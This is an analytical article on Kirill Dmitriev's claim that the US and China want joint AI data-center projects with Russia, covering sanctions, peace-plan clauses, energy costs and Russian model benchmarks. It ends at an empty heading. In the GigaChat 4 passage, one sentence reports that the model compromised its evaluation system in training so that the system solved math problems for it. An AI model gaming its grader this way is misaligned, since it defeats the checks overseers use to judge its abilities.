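# Russia's claim that the United States and China want joint AI projects with it

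## What Dmitriev said on 27 November 2026, and who he is

On Friday 27 November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev told reporters in Moscow that Russia sees foreign interest in joint artificial intelligence projects. He named China and the United States, and he mentioned data centers. He was speaking at AI Journey, a conference that the Russian bank Sberbank organizes. Dmitriev heads Russia's state investment fund and is an envoy of President Vladimir Putin. Russia has been fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine since February 2022, and the United States sanctioned both Dmitriev and his fund within days of the invasion. Americans who wanted to build AI infrastructure with him would be doing something very unusual.

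### The remark and its headlines

Prime's *Россия видит интерес США и Китая к совместным проектам в сфере ИИ* (2026), whose title means "Russia sees US and Chinese interest in joint AI projects", gives the Russian text of Dmitriev's remarks. Sputnik's *Entire Trump Team Committed to Peace Process in Talks on Ukraine* (2026) has an English version, in which he said Moscow saw interest from "both Chinese colleagues and even US colleagues" in working together on projects, including data centers. The Russian text also includes the word "even", so he evidently expected the US interest to surprise people.

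Both reports add "other countries" when they paraphrase him, but he names only two countries in the sentence they quote. He also did not say who the colleagues were. They could be ministers, company executives or fund managers he met at a summit. Prime and Sputnik belong to the same Russian state media group, so their agreement on the wording does little to confirm it independently, though nobody seems to dispute the quotation.

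"Russia sees interest" is a claim about what Moscow perceives. The headline of Vedomosti's *Дмитриев*, a report of the same remark in the Russian business daily, turned it into a claim that the US and China "are interested". Other headlines used the stronger word "discuss", which Dmitriev had used himself six weeks earlier. On 16 October, at an energy forum in Moscow, he said that Russia and the US were discussing joint data centers, some of them to run on Russian nuclear power, and that they already had a clear list of projects. Focus' *Россия хочет строить дата-центры с США и питать их от своих АЭС*, a Ukrainian report of that speech, noted that he gave no company names, sums or dates. Speaking later in St Petersburg, he claimed a "very active dialogue" with the US that included AI data centers, according to Life.ru's *Россия и США обсуждают создание совместных дата-центров для ИИ, сообщил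 Дмитриев*. "We see interest" is weaker than either of those statements. The phrasing of a corridor remark is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the talks he described in October had moved forward.

Dmitriev also said the same day that he could see Russia, the US and China having a joint data center in two to three years, perhaps one running on cheap Russian energy, though he conceded that "this may seem premature now." The Russian state news agency TASS (2026) began its report by saying that the three countries "could open" such a center. Dmitriev tied the idea to the meeting of Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, which ended in a joint declaration. He said the meeting had made it possible to assess the three countries' leadership in many fields, AI above all. In this second remark he was expressing a hope, and he did not say that any American or Chinese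 person had asked for a joint data center.

The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg (2026) noted that Dmitriev had not specified the location, capacity, investment or companies involved. Nobody announced a signed agreement, and the site reported that it was unclear whether the American or Chinese side had officially discussed the proposal. The missing capacity figure matters because a "joint data center" could be a hall drawing five megawatts, which a mid-sized company can afford, or a campus drawing a thousand, which would need its own power station.

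Besides discussing data centers that day, Dmitriev praised Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, and insisted that nuclear powers must keep talking, according to TASS's *Putin’s envoy praises top two US negotiators as peacekeepers, advocating dialogue*. TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks* reports that he recommended using AI to draft diplomatic agreements and suggested that Russian models could prepare "geopolitical breakthroughs". He also told reporters that Russia should seek partnerships, including Western ones, while concentrating on its own models and keeping them competitive. The day before, Putin had promised the same conference that work on "sovereign" AI would continue.

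### A financier with a line to Washington

Dmitriev is an investor by trade. The Kyiv Independent's *Who is Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's Trump-whisperer* reports that he was born in Kyiv in 1975 and went to California at 14 as one of the first Soviet exchange students. He took an economics degree at Stanford and an MBA at Harvard, and worked for McKinsey and Goldman Sachs. In 2000 he moved to Moscow. He worked in private equity there and then in Ukraine, where he ran a fund for the oligarch Victor Pinchuk. In 2011 he became chief executive of the new Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF).

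The RDIF invests Russian state money alongside foreign partners. The idea is that foreign investors will be less nervous about Russia if the Russian state has its own money in the same deal. Dmitriev's biography on the site of ABAC, the business advisory council of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, credits the RDIF with more than 100 projects and with partnerships "totaling more than $40 billion". The Kyiv Independent profile describes the $40 billion as investment across 100 deals. A partnership total, unlike an investment total, can include money that a partner promised but never invested, and this difference will matter for any data center the fund announces.

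Dmitriev has access to people close to both Putin and Trump. According to The Kyiv Independent, his wife, Natalia Popova, is deputy to Putin's daughter Katerina Tikhonova at the Innopraktika fund. After the 2016 US election, he and Rick Gerson, a friend of Kushner, drafted a two-page paper on possible areas of cooperation, but nothing came of it. DW's *Who is Russian Kremlin operative Kirill Dmitriev?* (2025) adds that he and Kushner discussed American investment in Russia during Trump's first term, and that no major projects resulted. He had more success in the Gulf. Abbas Gallyamov, a former Putin speechwriter, told DW that Dmitriev was the main organizer of Putin's 2023 trip to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Dmitriev and his fund also attracted investment from both countries while Western capital was leaving Russia.

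Putin made Dmitriev special envoy for investment and economic cooperation in February 2025 and let him keep the fund (TASS, 2025). The former Russian diplomat Boris Bondarev calls him "the channel to Witkoff". Since January 2026 the two men have also had a formal channel, a Russian-American working group on economic cooperation that Dmitriev heads and in which Witkoff represents the US, according to TASS. Dmitriev met Witkoff and Kushner at the airport when they landed in Moscow on 12 November, according to Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner arrive in Moscow for talks with Putin* (2026).

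Dmitriev, an investment envoy, talks about AI because he sees a data center as a capital project that needs land, electricity and a foreign partner. It resembles other projects he has pitched to the Trump administration, including a minerals agreement and nuclear power stations for Elon Musk's space projects. His role also makes it hard to know how far to trust him. Few Russians are better placed to know what Witkoff and Kushner say in private, but his job is to stir up American interest in Russia, and publicly claiming that the interest already exists helps him do it.

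### What a data center does with electricity

Data centers store data and run programs for users elsewhere. Those built for AI mainly train models and run them. In training, which can take months, the computers pass huge amounts of text, images or other data through a model and adjust its billions of internal numbers until its output improves. Running the finished model takes a new round of calculation for every question a user types.

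Both tasks are essentially multiplication and addition on an enormous scale. Ordinary processors are slow at this, so AI chips do the work, carrying out many thousands of these operations at once. A leading chip draws roughly a kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater, and may run day and night. A hundred thousand of them need around 100 megawatts, plus more for cooling, because nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Engineers therefore measure the size of data centers in megawatts, and countries with spare power see an opportunity.

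On 24 November Dmitriev posted on X that Russia had the cheapest and most abundant energy in the world for AI, and added, "Bottleneck solved." According to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*, he was commenting on an answer by the chatbot Grok that treated energy as the hard limit on AI. But electricity is only one of the two main inputs. The other is chips, and he did not say whose chips a joint data center would use.

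### The war and the talks in late November

Russia controlled about 20% of Ukraine at the end of November, according to a Reuters figure cited in Soha's *Nga*, a Vietnamese overview of the war. Ukraine's energy ministry had counted 79 attacks on energy and fuel sites in one week, while Ukraine was striking deep inside Russia, especially at the oil industry.

Diplomacy had restarted after a nine-month gap. Russian, Ukrainian and American delegations met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November and agreed on a large prisoner exchange. CBS News' *U.S. brokers another Russia-Ukraine prisoner swap* (2026) reported no sign of a breakthrough on a wider peace. The main obstacle was land, since Putin wants all of the eastern Donbas region, including the parts his army has not taken, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, refuses. In an interview published on 29 November, Zelensky offered to stop the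 fighting along the current front line, which he called a very big compromise, according to Báo Mới's *Tổng thống Zelensky chấp nhận đóng băng chiến tuyến* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump administration shelves business deal proposals to persuade Russia* reported that the Shenzhen summit had also produced nothing concrete on the war.

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said there was no date for the next round of talks, according to Report's *Ukraine, Russia, US and Europe could hold talks before Christmas* (2026). Five days later, the Kremlin's spokesman hoped for a meeting before the new year but still had no date, according to Sputnik's *Russia Expects Trilateral Russia-US-Ukraine Talks to Resume Before Year-End* (2026).

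On 25 November, two days before Dmitriev spoke, The Irish Times' *Donald Trump shelves plans for business deals with Russia* (2026) reported that Witkoff and Kushner had told European officials that corporate deals were no longer a core part of the US offer in these talks, because the Kremlin had shown little interest in ventures in energy and aviation. A US official called such reports "not accurate" and said that postwar economic engagement "continues to be an element". Cyprus Mail's *Trump shelves business incentives for Russia to end Ukraine war* (2026) reported that the story came from the Financial Times and that Reuters could not immediately verify it. If the story is right, Dmitriev was promoting joint projects after his own government had shown little interest in such deals.

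The Irish Times also reported that US officials have said repeatedly that the ventures they floated would not happen until the war was over, a condition Dmitriev left out. If the same holds for data centers, a peace settlement would have to come early enough to leave time to build them within "two to three years".

### What "joint project" could mean

Dmitriev's phrase covers at least three quite different arrangements.

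The simplest arrangement is a rental, in which a foreign company leases a site in Russia, buys Russian electricity, brings its own chips and runs its own models. Russia earns money from the rent and electricity but may get no use of the computers.

Joint ownership goes further, with Russian and foreign investors each putting in capital and holding shares in the data center. They have to agree on how to divide its computing capacity, who may enter the building and who can see the data inside. This arrangement would suit the RDIF, which exists to invest alongside foreigners, but any American partner would face the sanctions on the fund.

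Researchers from two or more countries could develop a model jointly without sharing a building. They would train it together and pool their data and methods, the things governments and AI companies guard most closely.

His second remark, about the three countries "having" a joint data center, sounds most like shared ownership, though his stress on cheap energy would fit a rental just as well. His position on models was less clear, since he wanted both Western partnerships and a focus on Russian models. Evidence for one arrangement should not count as evidence for another. If a Chinese cloud company rented data center space in Siberia, that would not show that Beijing wants to train models with Moscow, or anything about what Washington wants.

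### How much evidence "interest" needs

"Interest" can describe anything from a polite nod over dinner to a building site. It helps to grade the evidence in five steps, from weakest to strongest:

1. One side reports that the other is interested.
2. The other side confirms it in public, through a named official or company.
3. Both sign a document that names the project. A memorandum, which usually binds nobody, counts for less than a contract with sums and dates.
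4. The governments concerned license whatever their laws would otherwise forbid, such as payments to a sanctioned fund or exports of advanced chips.
5. Construction starts, with money spent and equipment on the site.

Dmitriev's first statement of 27 November belongs at step 1. His second barely qualifies for that step, because it reports only his own interest.

Vedomosti reported that the RDIF and a Chinese investment company, Yunze Capital, agreed on a long-term strategic partnership on 18 November. The agreement does not meet step 3, because Vedomosti describes its purpose as high-technology projects and industrial cooperation in general and mentions no data center. The US official's comment defending economic engagement with Moscow falls short of step 2, because the official was unnamed and was not talking about AI.

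## Russia's case: cheap power in exchange for partners

Dmitriev makes his argument piecemeal, in posts and conference answers. A foreign investor could take the combined argument seriously.

### The argument

Russia's case begins with the electricity AI companies need. They keep adding chips, but power stations and transmission lines can take years to build, so a company may own processors it cannot power. According to Vedomosti, Putin said at AI Journey on 26 November that shortages of electricity, grids and complex components were becoming the "bottleneck" in AI, though Dmitriev usually doesn't mention the components.

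Russia has plenty of gas, huge hydroelectric dams in Siberia and a state nuclear industry that builds reactors at home and abroad. Russian officials call some of this energy "locked". Gas in a field far from any pipeline, for example, has few buyers, so it is worth little where it lies. Moving electricity across a continent is expensive, but moving data through a cable is cheap, so it can make sense to build the data center next to the energy. Siberia's aluminum smelters are near the dams for a similar reason, and Russia in effect exports the electricity as metal.

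Russia's cold climate also helps. In May 2026 Dmitriev told Russian state television that power in Russia could be several times cheaper than in many other countries, especially in northern regions where nobody has to spend money on air conditioning, News.ru reported. This slightly overstates the savings, since densely packed chips need pumps and fans in any weather, but cold air replaces much of the refrigeration.

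Russia is short of chips and money. Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, blames a lack of computing capacity for the lag in Russian AI. Dmitriev has said that funding big energy projects with debt alone is inefficient at current interest rates. Foreign companies have chips, capital and customers who will pay for the computing. If Russia supplies the site and the power, and foreign companies supply the rest, both sides can gain.

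Russia's argument is strongest for a company that can't get enough power at home, because it has idle chips and might pay a lot to put them to work. For a company with enough power, a lower Russian tariff is only a saving to weigh against sanctions, war and distance. The argument therefore depends on a partner that has spare chips, is short of electricity and can't find a better site in, say, Canada or the Gulf. It also depends on Russian power being cheap, which is open to dispute.

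### Thirteen months of pitching

Dmitriev was making this case by 16 October 2025, when he told the Russian Energy Week forum that cheap power for data centers could be a lasting advantage for the Russian economy. He claimed only that Russia could supply the power more cheaply than other countries, which was more modest than his later claims. He credited Putin with the idea of using energy locked in local areas, and suggested funding such projects partly with pension money. According to Interfax, he mentioned foreign partners in the Middle East and Asia and said they were all ready to invest in Russian energy.

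A month later, Putin told the 2025 AI Journey conference that the growth of nuclear energy would let Russia keep expanding its computing power for AI, according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* (2025). He also wanted a national task force to coordinate work on homegrown generative models, which he considered vital to Russian sovereignty (Bryanski, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, 2025).

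On 26 March 2026, Dmitriev said Russia saw potential for joint AI projects with the United States, RIA Novosti reported. In May, he described Chinese partners' interest in building data centers in Russia as "huge" and said Russia could offer China the cheapest energy in the world for AI. He added that American investors might join some of the projects in Russia's partnership with China, according to TASS's *Russia considering projects with US investors as part of China partnership*. The idea of three-country projects was therefore already six months old when he tied it to the Shenzhen summit.

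In October 2026 he renewed his offer to the Americans and added reactors to it. On 16 October he said that the two countries had a clear list of projects and promised that they would announce new joint initiatives soon. He acknowledged "massive resistance" from various sides, Kommersant reported, but was encouraged by a Russian-American deal on diesel fuel, which he said had broken the ice. The following week he again claimed that Russia had the world's cheapest electricity for AI, the newspaper Vzglyad reported. "Bottleneck solved" followed on 24 November, and the remarks at AI Journey three days later.

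Over those thirteen months the claim grew from "cheaper than other countries" to "cheapest in the world", while the intended buyer kept changing. The change of buyers doesn't count against the claim, because anyone with a good product tries several customers. But all these statements come from the same man, so their repetition adds no evidence. He doesn't give a price per kilowatt-hour in any of the reports, though a buyer would probably ask for that first.

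### Putin's speech of 26 November

Putin spoke at AI Journey the day before Dmitriev, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan also took part. Putin's main theme was self-reliance. He said Russia was betting on sovereign foundation models, which are large general-purpose models of its own that developers can use to build many applications. He said the country must not end up in a situation "we have already experienced", in which someone presses a "button" and everything stops working. According to TASS, he considered it just as dangerous that foreigners might covertly use software for their own ends. Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026) quotes his explanation of the button: "Our partners simply left". He apparently meant Western companies that pulled out after the 2022 invasion.

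The fear is reasonable. If a Russian factory uses a foreign model over the internet, the model runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can cut the factory off in minutes. A model whose files are stored on Russian machines is much harder to stop, although those machines will eventually need spare parts.

Putin also worried about persuasion, saying that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly passes them to millions of users. He therefore wanted Russian institutions to digitize more archives for training and Russia to set its own requirements for the safety, quality and behavior of its models. Russians talk about foreign AI a great deal. In the spring of 2026, the social media analytics company Brand Analytics ranked AI services by popularity among Russian users. ChatGPT and Claude came first and second, ahead of Alice AI from the Russian search company Yandex. American services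 together scored 451.7 points and Russian ones 110.6, according to Vedomosti's *Алиса AI впервые вошла в топ‑3 самых популярных нейросетей в России* (2026). Putin rejected outright bans as unworkable. The news agency SIA reported that he proposed that phones in Russia offer a "choice window" of AI apps, including Russian ones, instead of a single preinstalled foreign app.

His position on infrastructure was closer to Dmitriev's. He called nuclear technology, in both large and small plants, Russia's most competitive advantage. He proposed public-private partnerships, in which the state and companies share costs and risks, to build data centers quickly and connect them to existing power stations, according to Interfax. A data center next to a power station may not have to wait for new transmission lines.

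He said that the most advanced models need huge new investments, that their commercial success is "most likely not guaranteed", and that banks that lend to such projects take a risk, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). Foreign investors could take on some of that risk, but TASS's long compilation of his statements doesn't include an invitation to them.

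Putin also proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036. He signed the current strategy, which runs to 2030, in 2019, and the government updated it in 2024, according to Kommersant. He had once said that the country that led in AI would rule the world, but he now argued that having the latest models no longer guarantees superiority, because a country also has to reorganize its economy around them. The argument has some merit, but it is also convenient for Russia, whose models are behind.

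### How far behind the Russian models are

Putin said in October that Russia had two large language models of its own. Sberbank makes GigaChat, and Yandex makes Alice AI, which replaced its YandexGPT line. Prime reported that on 28 October Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Putin's administration, said Russian models trailed American and Chinese ones by about 6 to 12 months but handled local matters far better, in Russia or any other country.

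Gref's estimates are less favorable to Russia. In June he put Russia six to eight months behind China, and China about half a year behind the United States, according to RIA Novosti. That adds up to a gap of 12 to 14 months between Russia and the United States. By September he put the gap with China at about six months and said it might persist, Life.ru reported, which still leaves Russia about a year behind the United States. By Gref's figures, Oreshkin's range looks right for China, but only its upper end fits the American lead. In July the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, praised the Russian models but said they could not compete with the leading American ones, according to the news service NSN.

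These admissions deserve more weight than boasts because all three men would rather praise Russian AI. Gref has more to gain from his explanation, since his bank builds AI models and would benefit if everyone agreed that Russia needs more computing capacity.

Independent tests would be better evidence than officials' estimates, but most of the available scores come from the developers or a Russian state body. Sberbank presented GigaChat 4 on the day of Putin's speech. In the bank's announcement, published by Business News This Week as *Sber unveils GigaChat 4, model capable of operating autonomously*, the model scores 86 for conversation in Russian, against 82 for Qwen 3.5 and 73 for GLM-5.3, both Chinese. On general tasks it ties with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 87. The bank names three models that GigaChat 4 beat in programming, but they don't include either of the two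 DeepSeek models in the comparison.

Sberbank published comparisons only with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and not with the closed models of the leading American companies. If its figures hold up, GigaChat 4 is level with some good Chinese open-weight models, but the figures don't show how far it is from the most advanced models. The bank has released the model under a license that lets anyone use and modify it, so outsiders can check the results, though none seems to have published any findings in the first week. The announcement also lists among the model's achievements that it compromised its evaluation system during training, so that the system solved math problems for the model instead of checking its answers.

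An older version, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, scored 81.4% on a Russian version of MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, in the GigaChat team's own submission to the Russian leaderboard MERA. Earlier, Dubow (2025) noted in *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language* that GigaChat MAX had reached 80% on MMLU more than a year after American models did. The two scores are not directly comparable, but if Dubow's and Gref's estimates of the lag are both roughly right, Russian developers have neither caught up nor fallen much further behind in about two years. A lag measured in months can also be misleading, because the same lag represents a larger difference in ability when the leaders speed up.

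Yandex does best on SLAVA, a test from the Presidential Academy, a state university. It has 14,000 questions on subjects such as Russian history, geography and national security, taken from official exam materials. According to Vedomosti's *Российские ИИ-модели заняли весь топ-6 в бенчмарке SLAVA* (2026), American and Chinese models held the top three places in November 2024, but Russian models held the top six in January 2026, with Yandex's Alice AI LLM first. SLAVA also grades whether answers fit Russia's "national values", so a model can lose marks for disagreeing with the state. The result supports Oreshkin's claim about local knowledge in Russia, but it doesn't show how well the models know other countries or how capable they are in general.

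Yandex has since released an experimental successor, Alice AI Foundation LLM, which CNews describes as good at answering questions in Russian. Yandex's Alice apps ranked among the world's top 15 by monthly audience, ahead of DeepSeek and Grok, in a list by the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Российская газета's *Алиса обошла DeepSeek, Grok и Perplexity в рейтинге Andreessen Horowitz* (2026). That reach is impressive, but Yandex builds Alice into its search engine and household devices, so audience size is weak evidence of the model's quality.

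### Partners and sovereignty

Dmitriev responds to the sovereignty problem by saying that Russia should have both foreign partners and competitive models of its own. Whether it can have both depends on the joint project.

A rental creates hardly any conflict. If the foreign company leaves, Russia loses a tenant, but GigaChat keeps working. The tenant is the one who should worry about being shut off, since the Russian state controls the electricity and the building. But a rental doesn't directly help Russian models. If power and grid connections are as scarce as Putin says, it could even hurt them by giving a foreign tenant electricity that Sberbank or Yandex could have used. The rent might pay for Russian computing capacity, if someone will sell Russia the chips.

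Joint ownership could help Russian models much more. According to Gref, the advantage in AI goes to whoever can run many experiments at once, and a share of a large data center would let Russian developers run more. Alexander Timoshenko, an engineer at the Moscow university MIET, told NSN that Russia would need at least two to three years to catch up with China if it designed and made its own hardware, but that it might take half a year with purchased equipment.

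Russian developers would then depend on machines that a foreign partner partly owns and probably has to maintain. They could limit this risk by training models in the joint data center and running the finished ones elsewhere, on computers only Russians control. If the partner withdrew, the next model would be delayed but the current one would keep working. That would be a weaker kind of sovereignty than Putin described, though perhaps a tolerable one. Russia already depends on foreign technology to some extent. The MERA entry for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra lists 32 Nvidia H100 chips and Nvidia's CUDA software.

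An American partner would have its own worry that any computing capacity that helped Russian models catch up could also help the Russian army. In April 2026, Putin held a Kremlin meeting on linking AI to national defense, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026).

Joint model development is the worst fit for Dmitriev's formula. At the April meeting, Putin asked that Russia develop and train foundation models without relying on foreign algorithm libraries at any stage. A model that Russians and Americans trained together would not meet that requirement, and the partners would also have to agree on whose values it should learn.

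Yet complete self-reliance would make Russian models worse. Researchers at ITMO, a university in St Petersburg, concluded in November that Russian text should make up only about 5 to 30% of a model's training data, CNews reported. The Russian-language internet alone is too small to support a competitive general model, and English remains the main language of science. Peskov said that Yandex had taken the "first little stone" of its platform from abroad rather than building the whole platform from scratch.

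Borrowing of that kind may be the easiest way to reconcile the two goals. Once a developer downloads an open-weight model, its foreign maker has no practical way to switch it off, although the model keeps the values it learned in training. But borrowing a model requires no joint data center or agreement with anyone, so it lends little support to Dmitriev's case.

At an investment forum around the start of December, Oreshkin described a narrower range of partners than Dmitriev had. According to the business magazine Expert, he said that sovereignty requires a country to have its own AI models, among other things, but does not rule out cooperation with friendly countries. China qualifies as friendly. Russia put the United States on its official list of unfriendly states in 2021, so the "Western players" whom Dmitriev wants as partners do not obviously qualify.

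## What Washington has offered and confirmed

The best American evidence for Dmitriev's claim predates it by a year. In November 2025 the Trump administration confirmed it had a 28-point draft plan for ending the war in Ukraine. Under point 13, the United States would have signed a long-term economic agreement with Russia, covering AI and data centers, as part of the country's return to the world economy. No American official seems to have said anything as specific about AI and Russia since.

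### Point 13 of the peace plan

Axios' *Trump's full 28-point Ukraine-Russia peace plan* has the full text. Under point 13, sanctions on Russia would be lifted in stages, case by case, and Russia would be invited to rejoin the G8, the club of large economies that suspended it in 2014. Point 13 also proposed a "long-term economic cooperation agreement" covering AI and data centers, along with energy, natural resources, infrastructure, Arctic rare earths and other business. It didn't specify any projects or sums, or whether the data centers would be in Russia, the United States or both.

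Accounts of who wrote the plan differ. According to Axios, Witkoff drafted it with input from Kushner and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, and consulted Dmitriev. *WSJ reconstructs how Trump's team drafted "peace plan" for Ukraine* (Kutielieva and Mazurenko, 2025) traces the first version to a flight from the Middle East in October 2025. Trump wanted a plan modeled on the one for Gaza, and his two envoys started writing on the plane. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *Make Money Not War*, reports that later that month they revised a draft at Witkoff's house in Miami Beach with Dmitriev, who "had largely shaped the document". *The Unfinished Plan for Peace in Ukraine*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that some senators said Rubio had told them the plan came from the Russians. The White House denied this, and Rubio then said publicly that the plan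 was real and meant as a starting point. CSIS also notes that some of the text reads like a translation.

If Dmitriev supplied the AI clause, it is partly his own proposal in an American plan. It is still some evidence for Russia's claim, because Trump personally endorsed the plan and his officials confirmed it. On the five-step scale, it comes close to step 2, public confirmation by the other side, though the officials confirmed a draft that mentioned data centers, not an interest in building one.

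Under Point 14, some of the money might have come from frozen Russian assets. Europe holds roughly $300 billion of frozen Russian central bank assets, according to the Journal. The plan put $100 billion of frozen Russian money into rebuilding Ukraine and the rest into a US-Russian investment vehicle for joint projects, to give both countries a reason not to return to conflict. In theory, the vehicle could have received up to $200 billion, enough to build many data centers. But the plan didn't connect it to AI, and CSIS found it hard to imagine either the Russians or the Europeans agreeing to the arrangement.

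Britain, France and Germany kept the AI clause in their counterproposal, making only minor wording changes to point 13, according to CSIS, although they rewrote point 14 to keep the Russian assets frozen until Russia paid for the damage. A month later, the clause was missing from a 20-point draft that Ukrainian and American negotiators had agreed on and sent to Moscow. Zelensky described the draft on 24 December 2025. In The Moscow Times' transcript of his description, *Zelensky Reveals New 20-Point Plan to End Ukraine War* (2025), data centers and AI appear only in the passage on a development fund for Ukraine. The 28-point plan had already included this fund and its AI clause.

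It is unclear whether Washington dropped the Russian clause or moved it to a separate US-Russian paper. There was a decent argument for moving it, since US-Russian business lies outside the scope of a settlement between Moscow and Kyiv, according to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center (2025). But Kyiv Post's *Zelensky Unveils Revised 20-Point Peace Plan* reported that the 20-point plan was one of four documents in preparation, and that the other three dealt with security guarantees and Ukraine's recovery.

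Bloomberg's *Russia Memo Sees Return to Dollar System in Pitch Made for Trump* (2026) describes an internal Russian memo that lists seven areas where Russian and US economic interests could converge, including natural gas, offshore oil and critical raw materials.

In both the American plan and the Russian memo, business would come after a deal to end the war. Under the 28-point plan, a new Russian invasion of Ukraine would also have cancelled Russia's benefits. Peskov accepted the same sequence in February 2026, when he said that meaningful cooperation would depend on a peace agreement, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Washington did once offer Russia AI cooperation in writing, but for after the war, which is still going on.

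### Why the American negotiators want business with Russia

Witkoff has explained his thinking at the greatest length. "Russia has so many vast resources, vast expanses of land," he told the Journal in 2025. He hoped that Russia, Ukraine and the United States would all become business partners, and thought that shared prosperity would "naturally be a bulwark against future conflicts". A data center would fit that theory as well as a mine would, but the Journal reported him raising AI data centers with officials in Kyiv, whom he had tried to interest in the idea that soldiers could disarm and earn Silicon Valley salaries running American-built centers.

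Kushner has said less on the record. He and Witkoff argue that the prospect of restored economic ties with the West could persuade Moscow to compromise over Ukraine, according to a Greek summary by Dnews of *New York Times* reporting. This bargaining incentive loses its force if Moscow isn't interested. On 22 November 2026, Kushner published a long statement on the negotiations that no longer mentioned economic incentives and focused on postwar security, *The Irish Times* reported.

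Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has defended easing sanctions on Russian oil for reasons to do with the oil market. In March 2026, after the American and Israeli war with Iran had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the Treasury began issuing short-term licenses for Russian oil that was already on tankers. On 15 April Bessent said Washington did not plan to extend them, but two days later the Treasury issued another, according to TASS's *US allows sales of Russian oil loaded before April 17 to continue* (2026). When it issued one more in May, Bessent said the aim was to give "the most vulnerable countries" access to energy, according to Fakti's *US lifts sanctions on Russian crude oil shipments until June 17* (2026). In October Trump said of Russian fuel, "this is diesel, which is what we need".

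These are three different motives: peace through prosperity, leverage in the talks, and cheaper fuel. Only Witkoff's would naturally lead to a jointly owned data center, and he was describing a future in peacetime.

Robert Agee, who heads the American Chamber of Commerce in Russia, comes closest to speaking for American business on the subject. On 8 June 2026 he said that the two countries could cooperate in space and on data center infrastructure, and that such business might follow from their negotiations, Vedomosti reported. Agee doesn't speak for the US government, and he represents companies with interests in Russia, so he has reason to want business with Russia to reopen. He named no company that wanted to build there. Anna Sytnik, who runs the Russian nonprofit Kolaboratoriya, told the newspaper the same day that one should separate the economic logic from the political feasibility.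 She thought the economic logic was sound because Russia has cheap energy, land, engineers and critical metals.

### The diesel deal

Dmitriev's favorite evidence of progress is a fuel deal. On Friday 9 October 2026, after a call with Putin, Trump announced that Russia would supply diesel to "the American and Global Marketplace", as quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Trump allows Russia to supply millions of tons of diesel to US*. Russia was to send more than 300,000 tonnes at once, 500,000 in November and 1 million immediately afterwards. Another 3 million would follow, depending on the state of Russia's refineries, which Ukrainian drones had been hitting for months. Mint's *Fuel deal gone too far?* (2026) puts the total at 4.8 million tonnes, or about 36 million barrels, and notes that neither government said who would pay.

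On the same day the Treasury issued a general license, a published permission for dealings that sanctions would otherwise forbid. It runs until 7 April 2027 and explicitly covers imports into the United States, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Issues General License 135 Authorizing Transactions Involving Russian-Origin Diesel Fuel*. Russia in turn relaxed its ban on diesel exports, which it had introduced because the refinery strikes left it short of fuel at home.

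Trump's reasons were mostly domestic. American diesel had reached $6.28 a gallon, up 70% since the war with Iran began on 28 February, and congressional elections were less than four weeks away. Dnews, citing the news site Axios, reports that Washington had asked Kyiv at least six times to stop striking Russian energy sites, and that Trump made the deal after Zelensky repeatedly ignored them. Zelensky and senior Democrats condemned the deal.

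Dmitriev was involved in the diesel deal. The Indian Express' *Trump’s Russian diesel deal* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that he asked for licenses on a September visit to Washington to let all the major Russian oil companies export diesel to the United States. The Straits Times' *First Russian diesel from Putin-Trump deal heading for US, data shows* reports that he later said the Treasury had asked his fund to help with difficult payment problems. Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, credited the fund with "significant support" for the first shipments, according to Outlook India's *Three Russian Tankers Sail To US With Diesel*. If these accounts are right, American officials will work with Dmitriev when the result matters enough to them.

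The first tanker, the Agioi Fanendes, loaded 40,000 tonnes at the Baltic port of Primorsk on 22 October and headed for New York. Its cargo equaled about 7% of the diesel Americans burn in a day. "We have massive amounts of oil coming into our country," Trump had told reporters, according to The Tribune's *US Treasury’s OFAC issues licence permitting Russian-origin diesel fuel imports* (2026). In November the ship came within about 740 kilometers of New York, then turned sharply away. The Insider's *Last of three tankers carrying Russian diesel to the U.S. turns back* reports that the other two tankers had already changed course. One, the Leruo, ended up in Brazil, and the other, the Talisman, appeared off Egypt, according to UNN's *Tankers carrying Russian diesel instead of U.S. diesel arrived in Brazil*.

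Focus reported on 12 November that a White House official had told the Financial Times talks with the owner of the Agioi Fanendes cargo were continuing. Two weeks later the ship was still in the North Atlantic. Novak said on 27 November that Russia's energy minister was in contact with the American side about the deal, but he had avoided a question about the ship the day before, according to the Greek site My Portal. Data from early December showed that no Russian diesel had gone to the United States in November.

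The tankers evidently had no American buyers. The Insider, citing the Washington Sun, reports that Trump administration officials had privately urged companies to take the fuel, but that the companies feared legal liability and damage to their reputations. Senators from both parties warned banks, ports and fuel distributors that they could be prosecuted under a 2022 law for importing it. New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, sent terminal operators a similar warning.

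Russia's seaborne diesel exports rose 42% in November to 436,000 barrels a day, with cargoes going to Turkey, Brazil and Morocco, according to Bloomberg data in the Ukrainian outlet Delo.ua. That is nearly 1.8 million tonnes, short of the 2.15 million Russia had planned but far above the 500,000 Trump had announced for November. Trump had promised fuel to "American and Global" buyers, so on a generous reading Russia exceeded its commitment. However, much of this diesel went to markets Russia had supplied before its own export ban, and American drivers saw no benefit. Diesel in the United States averaged $6.25 a gallon in the month after the deal, against $6.20 in the week Trump announced it, according to Wall Street Journal figures on the Ukrainian site Glavnoe.

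### Does diesel show that business can come before peace?

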